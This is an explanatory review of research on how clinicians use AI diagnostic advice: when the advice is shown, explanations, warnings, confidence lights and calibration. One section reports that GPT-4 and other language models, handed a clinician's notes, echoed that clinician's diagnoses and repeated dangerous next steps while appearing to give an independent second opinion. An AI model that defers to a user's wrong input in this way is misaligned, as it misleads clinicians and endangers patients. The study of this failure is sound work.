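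The GPs also chose their own questions, so an early suggestion of embolism could prompt them to ask about a sore calf. Early advice could not help Sibbald's participants gather information in this way because they all read the same written case. Prompting useful questions may be the main advantage of early advice, so the experiment is probably a better guide to reviewing finished notes than to interviewing a patient.

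### When the advice is wrong

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the danger of early advice more directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 skin images each, with an AI that was right on about four in five. They randomly assigned the physicians to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see it from the start. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion from the start did worse than those who answered first. Columbia DBMI described this same experiment as showing that physicians resist bad advice with a convincing rationale, so the order seems to matter even for doctors who are fairly hard to mislead. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the findings favor software that makes users commit to an initial hypothesis before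 they see the AI's output.

Giving advice after the doctor's own diagnosis would protect doctors from some wrong advice, but it could also stop them from using right advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and the other eight recorded their own answers first. After seeing the AI's output, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

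The table shows the radiologists' accuracy on the types of findings that experts usually agree about.

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Showing the AI from the start raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. At those rates, early advice would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, and the radiologists who saw it from the start were slightly more accurate overall (91% versus 90%). With so few radiologists, differences this small could be chance, so the two-thirds figure is only an illustration. It also assumes that a mistake caused by the AI is as bad as one the AI failed to correct.

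Late advice sometimes has a larger effect. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those with no AI were the least accurate. The researchers asked the physicians to think aloud and found that those who received late advice examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Thinking aloud might have made them take the advice more seriously.

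The best timing may also depend on how difficult the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Seeing the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis helped them on cases of medium difficulty but could make them worse on hard ones, which the researchers attribute to experts resisting a challenge to their authority. Seeing it from the start reduced this resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases.

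Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, even found that doctors agreed more closely with the AI when its advice came late. They tested doctors on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease with PULSE, an LLM-based system that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed PULSE's output, while three other junior specialists and three residents had it from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% with late advice and 45% to 62% with early advice. But the doctors with late advice were right and wrong on nearly the same cases as PULSE. Either the doctor or PULSE, but not both, was right in 6% to 15% of cases with late advice, compared with 12% to 37% with early advice.

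The groups were tiny and included doctors with different experience, so the order may not explain the result. Confidence could also help explain why these doctors responded to late advice and the veterinary radiologists didn't. The radiologists were doing a routine task they were good at, while the junior specialists had been right on only about 35% of the hormonal cases on their own, so they had good reason to take advice.

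### GPT-4 first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a customized GPT-4. Seventy American physicians worked on the same six cases as in the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues. Twenty-seven pasted each case into GPT-4 and saw its diagnoses and recommended next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first using conventional resources, then pasted in both the case and their answers. GPT-4 then produced its own analysis, followed by a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses and criticizing each one. Physicians in the AI-first group could choose to see this comparison too.

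Physicians averaged 85% on the points rubric when the AI's advice came before their own diagnosis and 82% when it came after, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 percentage points), but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. However, the group that saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). GPT-4 averaged 87% by itself, so following it more closely should have raised scores.

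The 75% comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI's suggestions, so their rise to 82% includes any benefit from reconsidering the case, as in the experiments without a control group. The AI-first group also did better than that 75%, but this compares different physicians, whom the researchers had assigned to see the AI first or second in small groups instead of individually.

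When the AI's advice came second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The increases were also larger, totaling 102 points on the four-point scale for these items, compared with 13 for the decreases. Only one case fell by more than one point. A physician could lose a point by choosing a worse test while keeping the right diagnosis, so these scores don't show how many diagnoses were gained or lost. Still, GPT-4's advice seems to have done far more good than harm on these cases, where it was usually right.

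These physicians revised their answers much more readily than the GPs who were shown a list of possible diagnoses late. Even the 14 in the AI-second group who never asked GPT-4 a question changed something after reading its analysis. They had more to change under the rubric, since they could improve their supporting evidence or next steps without giving up a diagnosis. The point-by-point comparison may also have helped, because a specific criticism of your own answer is harder to overlook than a list of other possible diagnoses.

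### When the second opinion isn't independent

Advice that comes after the doctor's own diagnosis is most useful if it is independent, and GPT-4's often wasn't. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but the physicians pasted in both together. The researchers checked a sample of 29 conversations from each group. When GPT-4 had the physician's answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had only the case, its analysis included all three of a matching physician's diagnoses 3% of the time.

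A physician can't easily notice this. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the lung clot enters pneumonia, bronchitis and pleurisy, and the model's list includes all three. The doctor may take this as confirmation from a second expert, when the model has partly repeated what she entered.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used simulated clinicians to measure how a clinician's notes affect the AI's advice. They gave 61 published cases to eight language models, some at several reasoning settings, making 21 versions in all. Each version analyzed the cases alone, then with notes from an expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, and with notes from a clinician who had missed it. The researchers always told the models to do their own analysis.

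The misleading notes lowered the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell the most, by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points with reasoning turned off but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The expert's notes raised the rate by an average of 20.4 points, although a model could achieve that just by copying the correct diagnosis from the notes.

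Advice that a model like GPT-4o gives after the doctor's own diagnosis therefore gets worse when that diagnosis is wrong, which is when the doctor most needs the advice to be right. Similarly, residents who missed the correct diagnosis were also less likely to get QMR to display it. GPT-4o also repeated most of the dangerous next steps in the misleading notes, including 78% of those that clinicians had judged potentially fatal. The version of Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning repeated 11%.

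Software could avoid much of this by running the model on the case alone, storing the result and showing it only after the doctor has answered. Lopez and colleagues also found that, in the three models they tried, telling the model the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes. Keeping doctors' diagnoses out of the prompt would be harder in a hospital than in an experiment, because the patient's record may already contain a colleague's wrong diagnosis.

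## Do explanations, warnings or confidence signals stop doctors following wrong advice?

None of these reliably stops doctors following wrong advice. Explanations can make both right and wrong advice more convincing, and general warnings have had inconsistent effects. Signals that flag the suggestions most likely to be wrong look more promising, but they depend on having a separate way to spot the errors. Researchers are interested in these remedies partly because the alternatives have limits. Twenty hours of AI training didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice, and withholding advice until a doctor has answered can also stop her using it when it is right.

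### Heat maps from a biased model

An explanation should let a doctor check how an AI reached its answer. If the AI diagnosed pneumonia because of something outside the lungs, a doctor who can see this should ignore the diagnosis. This is why the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

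That article describes the best-known test of the idea, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online experiment. Each clinician saw nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

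The Hospitalist reports that the first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with a model's ratings of the three diseases, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, adds that three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three a systematically biased one. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or older.

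The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. A heat map colors the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model's output. For the model that relied on age, the heat map colored the bones, which become less dense as people get older. The accuracy figures in the table come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

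| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased ratings lowered that by 11.3 percentage points, and heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Heat maps also seemed to add 1.5 points when the model was working properly, so the small improvement may not mean that anyone had spotted the bias. Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have.

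The result is more discouraging because the test conditions favored heat maps. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' maps focused completely on irrelevant areas, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice. But two-thirds of the participants didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by a patient's demographics, so many had no particular reason to look for such bias.

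### Why a heat map can miss the problem

If an explanation colors the collarbone, a clinician has to know what that means before it can make her doubt the model. She might take it for noise, or assume that the model was reasonably using the patient's age, since older people do get pneumonia more often. She also sees one patient at a time, but a bias is a pattern across many patients. If she saw the model's results for a hundred people over 80 together, she would probably notice that it had diagnosed nearly all of them with pneumonia.

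Other biases may not show on the heat map. Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior authors, gives the example of a model that rates women as lower-risk because it learned from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. Its heat map could still be centered on the heart, where a doctor would expect it.

A map like this shows which parts of the image the model relied on, but not why they led to its answer. In the lung-clot case, a map centered on the hazy patch in the woman's right lung would look reasonable next to a diagnosis of pneumonia, even though a clot caused the patch. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations, reports that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong AI answers.

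Explanations sometimes help. In the medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy X-rays classified correctly, was 83.8% for radiologists whose AI explained its output and 79.1% for those whose AI didn't (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased X-rays, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with explanations and 68% without.

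Radiologists may have benefited more than hospital generalists because they are presumably better at judging whether a highlighted area really contains a lesion. But specialists don't always gain much from highlighting. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The extra 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

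### A box or a comparison picture

The type of explanation can matter too. In another American experiment, 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the disease the AI suggested.

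| | Box on the X-ray | Comparison picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis after right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did clearly better with boxes when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they did about equally badly with either format, missing the correct diagnosis roughly three times in four. For an X-ray showing a dislocated joint where the collarbone meets the breastbone, all 75 physicians who saw a box with the right advice got the diagnosis right, compared with three of the 23 who saw a box with the wrong advice.

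Physicians spent hardly any longer on wrong advice than on right advice, which suggests that most of them didn't notice the errors. They also agreed with the AI faster when it drew a box, whether or not it was right. The researchers interpret this as a sign of reliance without verification, which it might be, but looking at a box also takes less time than comparing two X-rays.

Every physician saw one of the two types of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether wrong advice would have done less harm with no explanation. Boxes seem the better of the two, because at the rates in the table they would lead to more correct diagnoses overall for any AI that is right more than about a quarter of the time.

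### Reasons and citations from language models

A doctor can check a language model's written reasons against the case more easily than a patch of color on an image. Spitzer and colleagues showed one group of radiologists GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. This group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's plain answer (0.3 to 14.2).

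However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning and on 15 when it gave a plain answer. One more case with the right advice could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five percentage points, so the reasoning itself may have contributed little of the 7.2-point advantage over plain answers. That advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

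The reasoning at least seems safer than a list of possible diagnoses. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, reports that radiologists who saw a list of five were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors are used to working with such lists.

Citations are another way to let doctors check a model's answer. The table covers decisions in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues where either the physician or the assistant was right, but not both. It groups them by whether the physician thought any cited source supported the assistant's answer.

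| | At least one citation seemed to support the assistant | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, accepted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, resisted the wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones, 15 of them in cases where they thought a citation supported the assistant. The citations may not have caused all 15 changes. The researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations, and physicians who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources.

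Physicians also had reason to take the citations seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, the assistant was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one source, and 66% when they didn't. Checking the sources is therefore useful, but it offers little protection against a wrong answer with a plausible reference.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is much simpler than an explanation, and it should make people check the advice before accepting it, even if they don't know how the AI works. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this on people with no special expertise, using an invented disease.

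In the first experiment, 175 university students with an average age of 18.5 pretended to be clinicians. They looked at pictures of dark and light cells and decided whether a patient had the disease based on which color was more common. A simulated AI labeled 60 of the pictures and mislabeled all ten that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table shows how often students got those ten wrong.

| What students read beforehand | Errors where the AI was wrong |
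|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize an AI's errors than its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. The only clear difference was between the students who read about the 20% error rate and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures.

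A vaguer warning, that AI systems "are not infallible", has had mixed results. Among 198 adults recruited online, those who read it made errors on about 17% of the pictures where the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. In a repeat with 243 new participants, the rates were not clearly different, at 32% and 35%. A third group in the repeat worked without AI and made errors on only 4% of the same pictures.

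The students in these experiments could easily have caught the AI's mistakes, since they only had to judge which color was more common. A doctor who reads a similar warning before seeing the woman with the lung clot would still have to find a reason to doubt pneumonia. But doctors might take a warning more seriously than students classifying imaginary tissue, because they are used to being responsible for patients. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect would be in medicine.

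They do suggest that a general warning may not be enough, because knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't tell a doctor which of its suggestions are wrong. The students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its errors the most, yet they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either of the other groups' estimates.

### A traffic light for each answer

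A signal attached to each suggestion could supply that missing information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar test of 72 AI-trained physicians using ChatGPT-5.1, run by the same team as the earlier Pakistani trial. This time, both groups received six recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and colored light for each recommendation.

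Three language models produced the ratings. The trial's registry entry lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the model the physicians were consulting. Each rated its confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange in between.

Physicians with the reminder and lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the rubric than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, it would be about 15 points on each. In the earlier trial, planted errors seem to have lowered scores by about 28 points on the vignettes that contained them. The reminder and lights may therefore have prevented about half of that drop, but this is a rough comparison, and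 the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The researchers call the intervention a nudge, meaning that it directs physicians' attention without restricting what they can do. But a red light also gives a physician evidence from other models that this particular answer may be wrong. She might do just as well by following the light without looking at the case more carefully. To separate the effect of closer attention from the effect of this information, the researchers would have needed a group that saw only the reminder, or one whose lights were random.

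The benefit will depend on how good the ratings are. Another model may fairly easily catch an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation. Natural errors could be harder to catch, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. If all three models thought the woman with the lung clot had pneumonia, the doctor would see a reassuring light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than seeing no light.

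Even with a good light, a larger share of red lights would be false alarms in practice than in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 100 recommendations were wrong, it would correctly turn red 40 times and give five false alarms. If only ten were wrong, it would correctly turn red eight times and give nine false alarms, and doctors might soon learn to ignore the red lights.

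### Hiding the advice most likely to mislead

Doctors may also follow advice that is clearly marked as uncertain. In a Chinese experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in knee MRIs from 200 patients, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI displayed a color-coded confidence level for each diagnosis. The researchers had also shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to depend on it when its confidence was low.

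The AI raised overall accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the 8,000 pairs of readings, it led clinicians to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and abandon 132 right ones. But on scans where its displayed confidence was only 25%, clinicians did worse with it than without it, despite the warning. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

The researchers therefore proposed withholding the AI diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Their results showed that this happened when the AI's estimated probability of a tear was between about 10% and 88%, which was the case for 16 of the 200 MRIs. They then estimated what would have happened if the clinicians had read those 16 without AI.

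| | All advice shown | Doubtful advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses lost to wrong advice | 132 | 77 |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 833 | 806 |
| Total mistakes | 290 | 265 |

Hiding the AI's advice when its confidence was low would have prevented 55 lost diagnoses but also 27 corrections, because some of that advice was right. This is a net benefit if the two count equally, but it would have raised overall accuracy only from 96.4% to 96.7%. The other 77 lost diagnoses would have remained because they followed wrong advice given with higher confidence.

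These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the range and estimated its benefit using the same readings, so it would likely work less well on new patients. No one read MRIs with some of the advice missing, so the estimate reuses each clinician's answer from the session without AI.

A hospital clinician who is used to seeing the AI's diagnosis would notice when it was missing. She might look at the scan more carefully if she knew why it was missing, but otherwise she might assume nothing was wrong, as some mammogram readers in Britain seem to have done when the software left a cancer unmarked.

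## Does advice make clinicians more confident, and is the confidence justified?

Advice usually makes clinicians more confident, sometimes more than their improvement in accuracy justifies. It may also make their confidence a poorer guide to which of their diagnoses are right, although only one of the trials below measured this both before and after advice. There is very little evidence on what clinicians do differently once they are more confident.

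### What it means to be well calibrated

Calibration is how well clinicians' stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a doctor makes ten diagnoses and is 80% sure of each, eight should be right. If only five are right, she is overconfident, and if all ten are right, she is underconfident.

A well-calibrated doctor may still be unable to tell which of her diagnoses are wrong. In the invented example below, a doctor diagnoses 20 cases alone and then with one of three programs.

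| | Her confidence | Right answers | Well calibrated? | Can she tell which are right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% on all 20 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Program A | 80% on all 20 | 12 | No | No |
| Program B | 80% on all 20 | 16 | Yes | No |
| Program C | 90% on ten, 30% on ten | 9 of the first ten, 3 of the others | Yes | To a large extent |

Program A raises only her confidence. Program B raises her accuracy by the same amount as her confidence, so she stays well calibrated. Program C leaves her average confidence and accuracy at 60%, but she now knows which ten diagnoses need another look. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity, to distinguish it from calibration. A researcher who reports only the change in average confidence can't distinguish Program A from Program B and would miss the benefit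 of Program C.

### How well doctors judge their own diagnoses

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) compared confidence with correctness among medical students, residents and faculty internists. The study had the same numbers of people and cases as the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR, so it almost certainly used the answers that the trial's participants gave before consulting the programs.

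Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005) explains that participants rated from 1 to 4 whether they would ask for further help with the case, and the researchers used this rating to measure confidence. In the table, kappa measures agreement between confidence and correctness. It would be 1 if participants were confident exactly when they were right, and 0 if the two matched no more often than by chance. The students' accuracy and the last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

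| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Confident and wrong, as a share of all cases | 6% | 15% | 13% |
| Confident, as a share of wrong answers | 7% | 27% | 26% |
| Unsure, as a share of right answers | 63% | 50% | 46% |

Confidence was only weakly linked to correctness at every level of training. The two matched in 78% of students' cases, compared with 63% for residents and 64% for faculty. The students' higher figure is little evidence that they judged themselves better, because a student who doubted every answer would have matched in 74% of cases. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the cases were too hard for the students and that they knew it.

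Asking doctors whether they would seek help is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a careful doctor who is already fairly sure may still look something up and be counted as unsure. The true share of confident mistakes could therefore be higher than these figures.

In a later experiment, general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder cases, and their confidence barely changed with difficulty. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *study physician confidence not linked to diagnostic accuracy*, they were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten. If a rating of 6.4 means 64% sure, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

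### Why this matters for tools that wait to be asked

If doctors have to open a diagnostic program themselves, its usefulness depends on their knowing when they need it. Residents and faculty felt confident about about a quarter of their wrong diagnoses, so they probably would not have asked for help with those. They were unsure about roughly half of their correct diagnoses. Consulting a program on these could reassure them, but it could also lead them to abandon a correct answer, a danger Friedman raised.

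Friedman and colleagues conclude that decision support can't rely only on doctors' own sense of when they need it. But if it gave advice on every case, doctors would have to read a lot of advice they didn't need. Friedman wanted a balance between the two. One option would be for software to interrupt only when its diagnosis differs from the doctor's, though it would need access to the doctor's diagnosis.

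A confident doctor may not take advice even when it appears automatically. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, asked 52 dermatologists to rate how malignant 25 skin lesions looked and decide whether to cut each one out. The dermatologists then saw a program's rating and recommendation and could revise their own. They changed their minds in 24% of the cases where the program disagreed with them, and were significantly less likely to do so when they had been confident. More experienced dermatologists also changed their minds slightly less often. It made no difference whether the program recommended surgery or advised against it.

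Dreiseitl and Binder conclude that physicians are "quite susceptible" to such recommendations, but the dermatologists kept their own answer about three times in four. Whether they were right to do so depends on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In a 2025 experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were even less willing to change their answers. They accepted the AI's right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where their own was wrong, and kept their own right answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong.

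Confidence can also help a doctor resist bad advice. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. Ideally, a doctor would be confident only when she was right, so she would resist bad advice and accept good advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of data on radiologists, offers some support for this. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy tended to improve more with it. This association doesn't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make AI more useful to them.

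### What happens to confidence after advice

Average confidence rose slightly in five of the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled. In the Barrett's esophagus videos, confidence fell when Roser and colleagues took the AI away, but accuracy did not fall.

Advice often changes clinicians' confidence without changing their diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone, then reassessed them with AI four weeks later while seeing their first answers. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with one of the top two confidence scores rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with two experts went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

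The residents did improve on the most important cases. With AI, they put 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy in a suspicious category, up from 72%, so some of their extra confidence may have been justified. Their confidence may also have risen partly because they were seeing the images a second time, and no group reread the images without AI to test this.

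In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence, and in 271 of these they gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason. The researchers suggest this may be passive reassurance. But residents had only three reasons to choose from, and none was that the AI had agreed with their reading. It is often sensible to feel surer when a second opinion matches your own, and a resident who felt surer for that reason might have chosen "trust in AI" as the closest option.

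The Swedish eardrum experiment is more informative because Hedman and colleagues reported confidence separately for right and wrong advice. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

| | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 images with right advice | 67% | 83% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 images with wrong advice | 41% | 25% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

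Wrong advice didn't raise participants' average confidence, but it lowered their accuracy, so the same level of confidence was less justified. If 1 on the confidence scale means 0% sure and 6 means 100%, a score of 3.2 is 44%. That was close to their accuracy of 41% before the wrong advice, but 19 points above their accuracy afterwards. Participants were still less sure about these three images than about the rest, so low confidence remained a useful sign that a diagnosis might be wrong.

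However, the averages could hide a rise in confidence among participants who adopted the wrong suggestion and a fall among those who resisted it.

### A small study of autism referrals

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested their own software, which underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software's help and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 1.31 when the suggestion was right and 1.40 when it was wrong.

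Clinicians' confidence evidently didn't track whether the software was right, but only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the 40% is four right answers out of ten. If one clinician had chosen "confident" instead of "very confident", the average of 1.40 would have fallen to 1.30 and the difference would have disappeared. One of the two cases with wrong suggestions also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism.

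Across all 84 decisions, confidence averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, while accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without. Leroy and colleagues write that participants were significantly more confident with the software, but the p-value was .058, just above the usual .05 threshold. Their analysis also seems to have treated each clinician's four decisions as independent, which would tend to overstate the evidence. The result is best treated as inconclusive. Most of the apparent rise came from participants who hadn't finished their medical training, whose average went from 0.70 to 1.15, while the average for those who had finished barely changed.

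### Good averages, poor warning

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) measured all three effects described earlier. They randomly assigned 68 German students to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Students in the ChatGPT group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then entered the case into ChatGPT and answered again. The researchers subtracted accuracy from confidence to get an overconfidence score. The ChatGPT group's accuracy beforehand can be calculated from the other figures.

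| | Average confidence | Correct main diagnosis | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 61% | 32% | +28 points |
| ChatGPT group, before using it | 52% | 46% | +6 points |
| ChatGPT group, after using it | 70% | 78% | −7 points |

The students' confidence rose by 18 points and their accuracy by even more, so confidence minus accuracy went from +6 to −7. Roemer and colleagues describe the students as almost perfectly calibrated beforehand and worry about a shift toward underconfidence. But the two gaps are about the same size, so overall calibration was hardly any worse than before.

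More worryingly, the researchers found no link between students' confidence and their accuracy after they used ChatGPT. Before using it, students were more likely to be right when they felt surer. The 95% confidence interval for the later estimate is wide (−0.61 to 0.70) and includes the earlier value of 0.46, so the before-and-after comparison alone doesn't prove that the link weakened. But the students who never used ChatGPT also showed a clear link, which makes a real change more likely.

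One case may help explain this. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and about 74% of the ChatGPT group initially diagnosed her correctly. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease, and the share of correct answers fell to 53%. If students trusted ChatGPT about equally on all three cases, they would have felt almost as sure of this answer as of their answers to the two cases where it helped. Two students with the right diagnosis asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the childhood disease and kept their answer.

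Average confidence can therefore closely match average accuracy even when confidence is no lower for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. If a supervisor had asked these students which of their diagnoses to double-check, their answers might have been useful before they used ChatGPT and much less useful afterwards.

How closely doctors' confidence matches their accuracy also seems to depend on whom they hold responsible for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 Chinese physicians ten vignettes with advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians who read that they and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally were right in 50% of cases, with a gap of 38 points between confidence and accuracy. A comparison group that read no such statement was right in 59%, with a gap of 15 points. When the software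 reminded physicians of their responsibility at the moment they disagreed with the AI, they were right in 72%, with a gap of 4 points.

The reminders may have worked better than a statement at the start because they came when physicians were deciding whether to change their answers. But the physicians weren't responsible for real patients. The experiment shows that the wording around AI advice can affect calibration, but because every group had the advice, it doesn't show whether the advice itself improved or worsened calibration.

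### When extra confidence does harm

Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that the woman with the lung clot has pneumonia, but plans a CT scan because the woman's flight and aching calf worry her. A program also suggests pneumonia. The doctor is now 90% sure, so she cancels the scan and sends the woman home with antibiotics. The diagnosis was wrong both before and after the advice, so counting lost diagnoses would miss the harm, even though the suggestion led the doctor to cancel a scan that would have found the clot. If the woman had had pneumonia, the same rise in confidence would have spared her an unnecessary scan.

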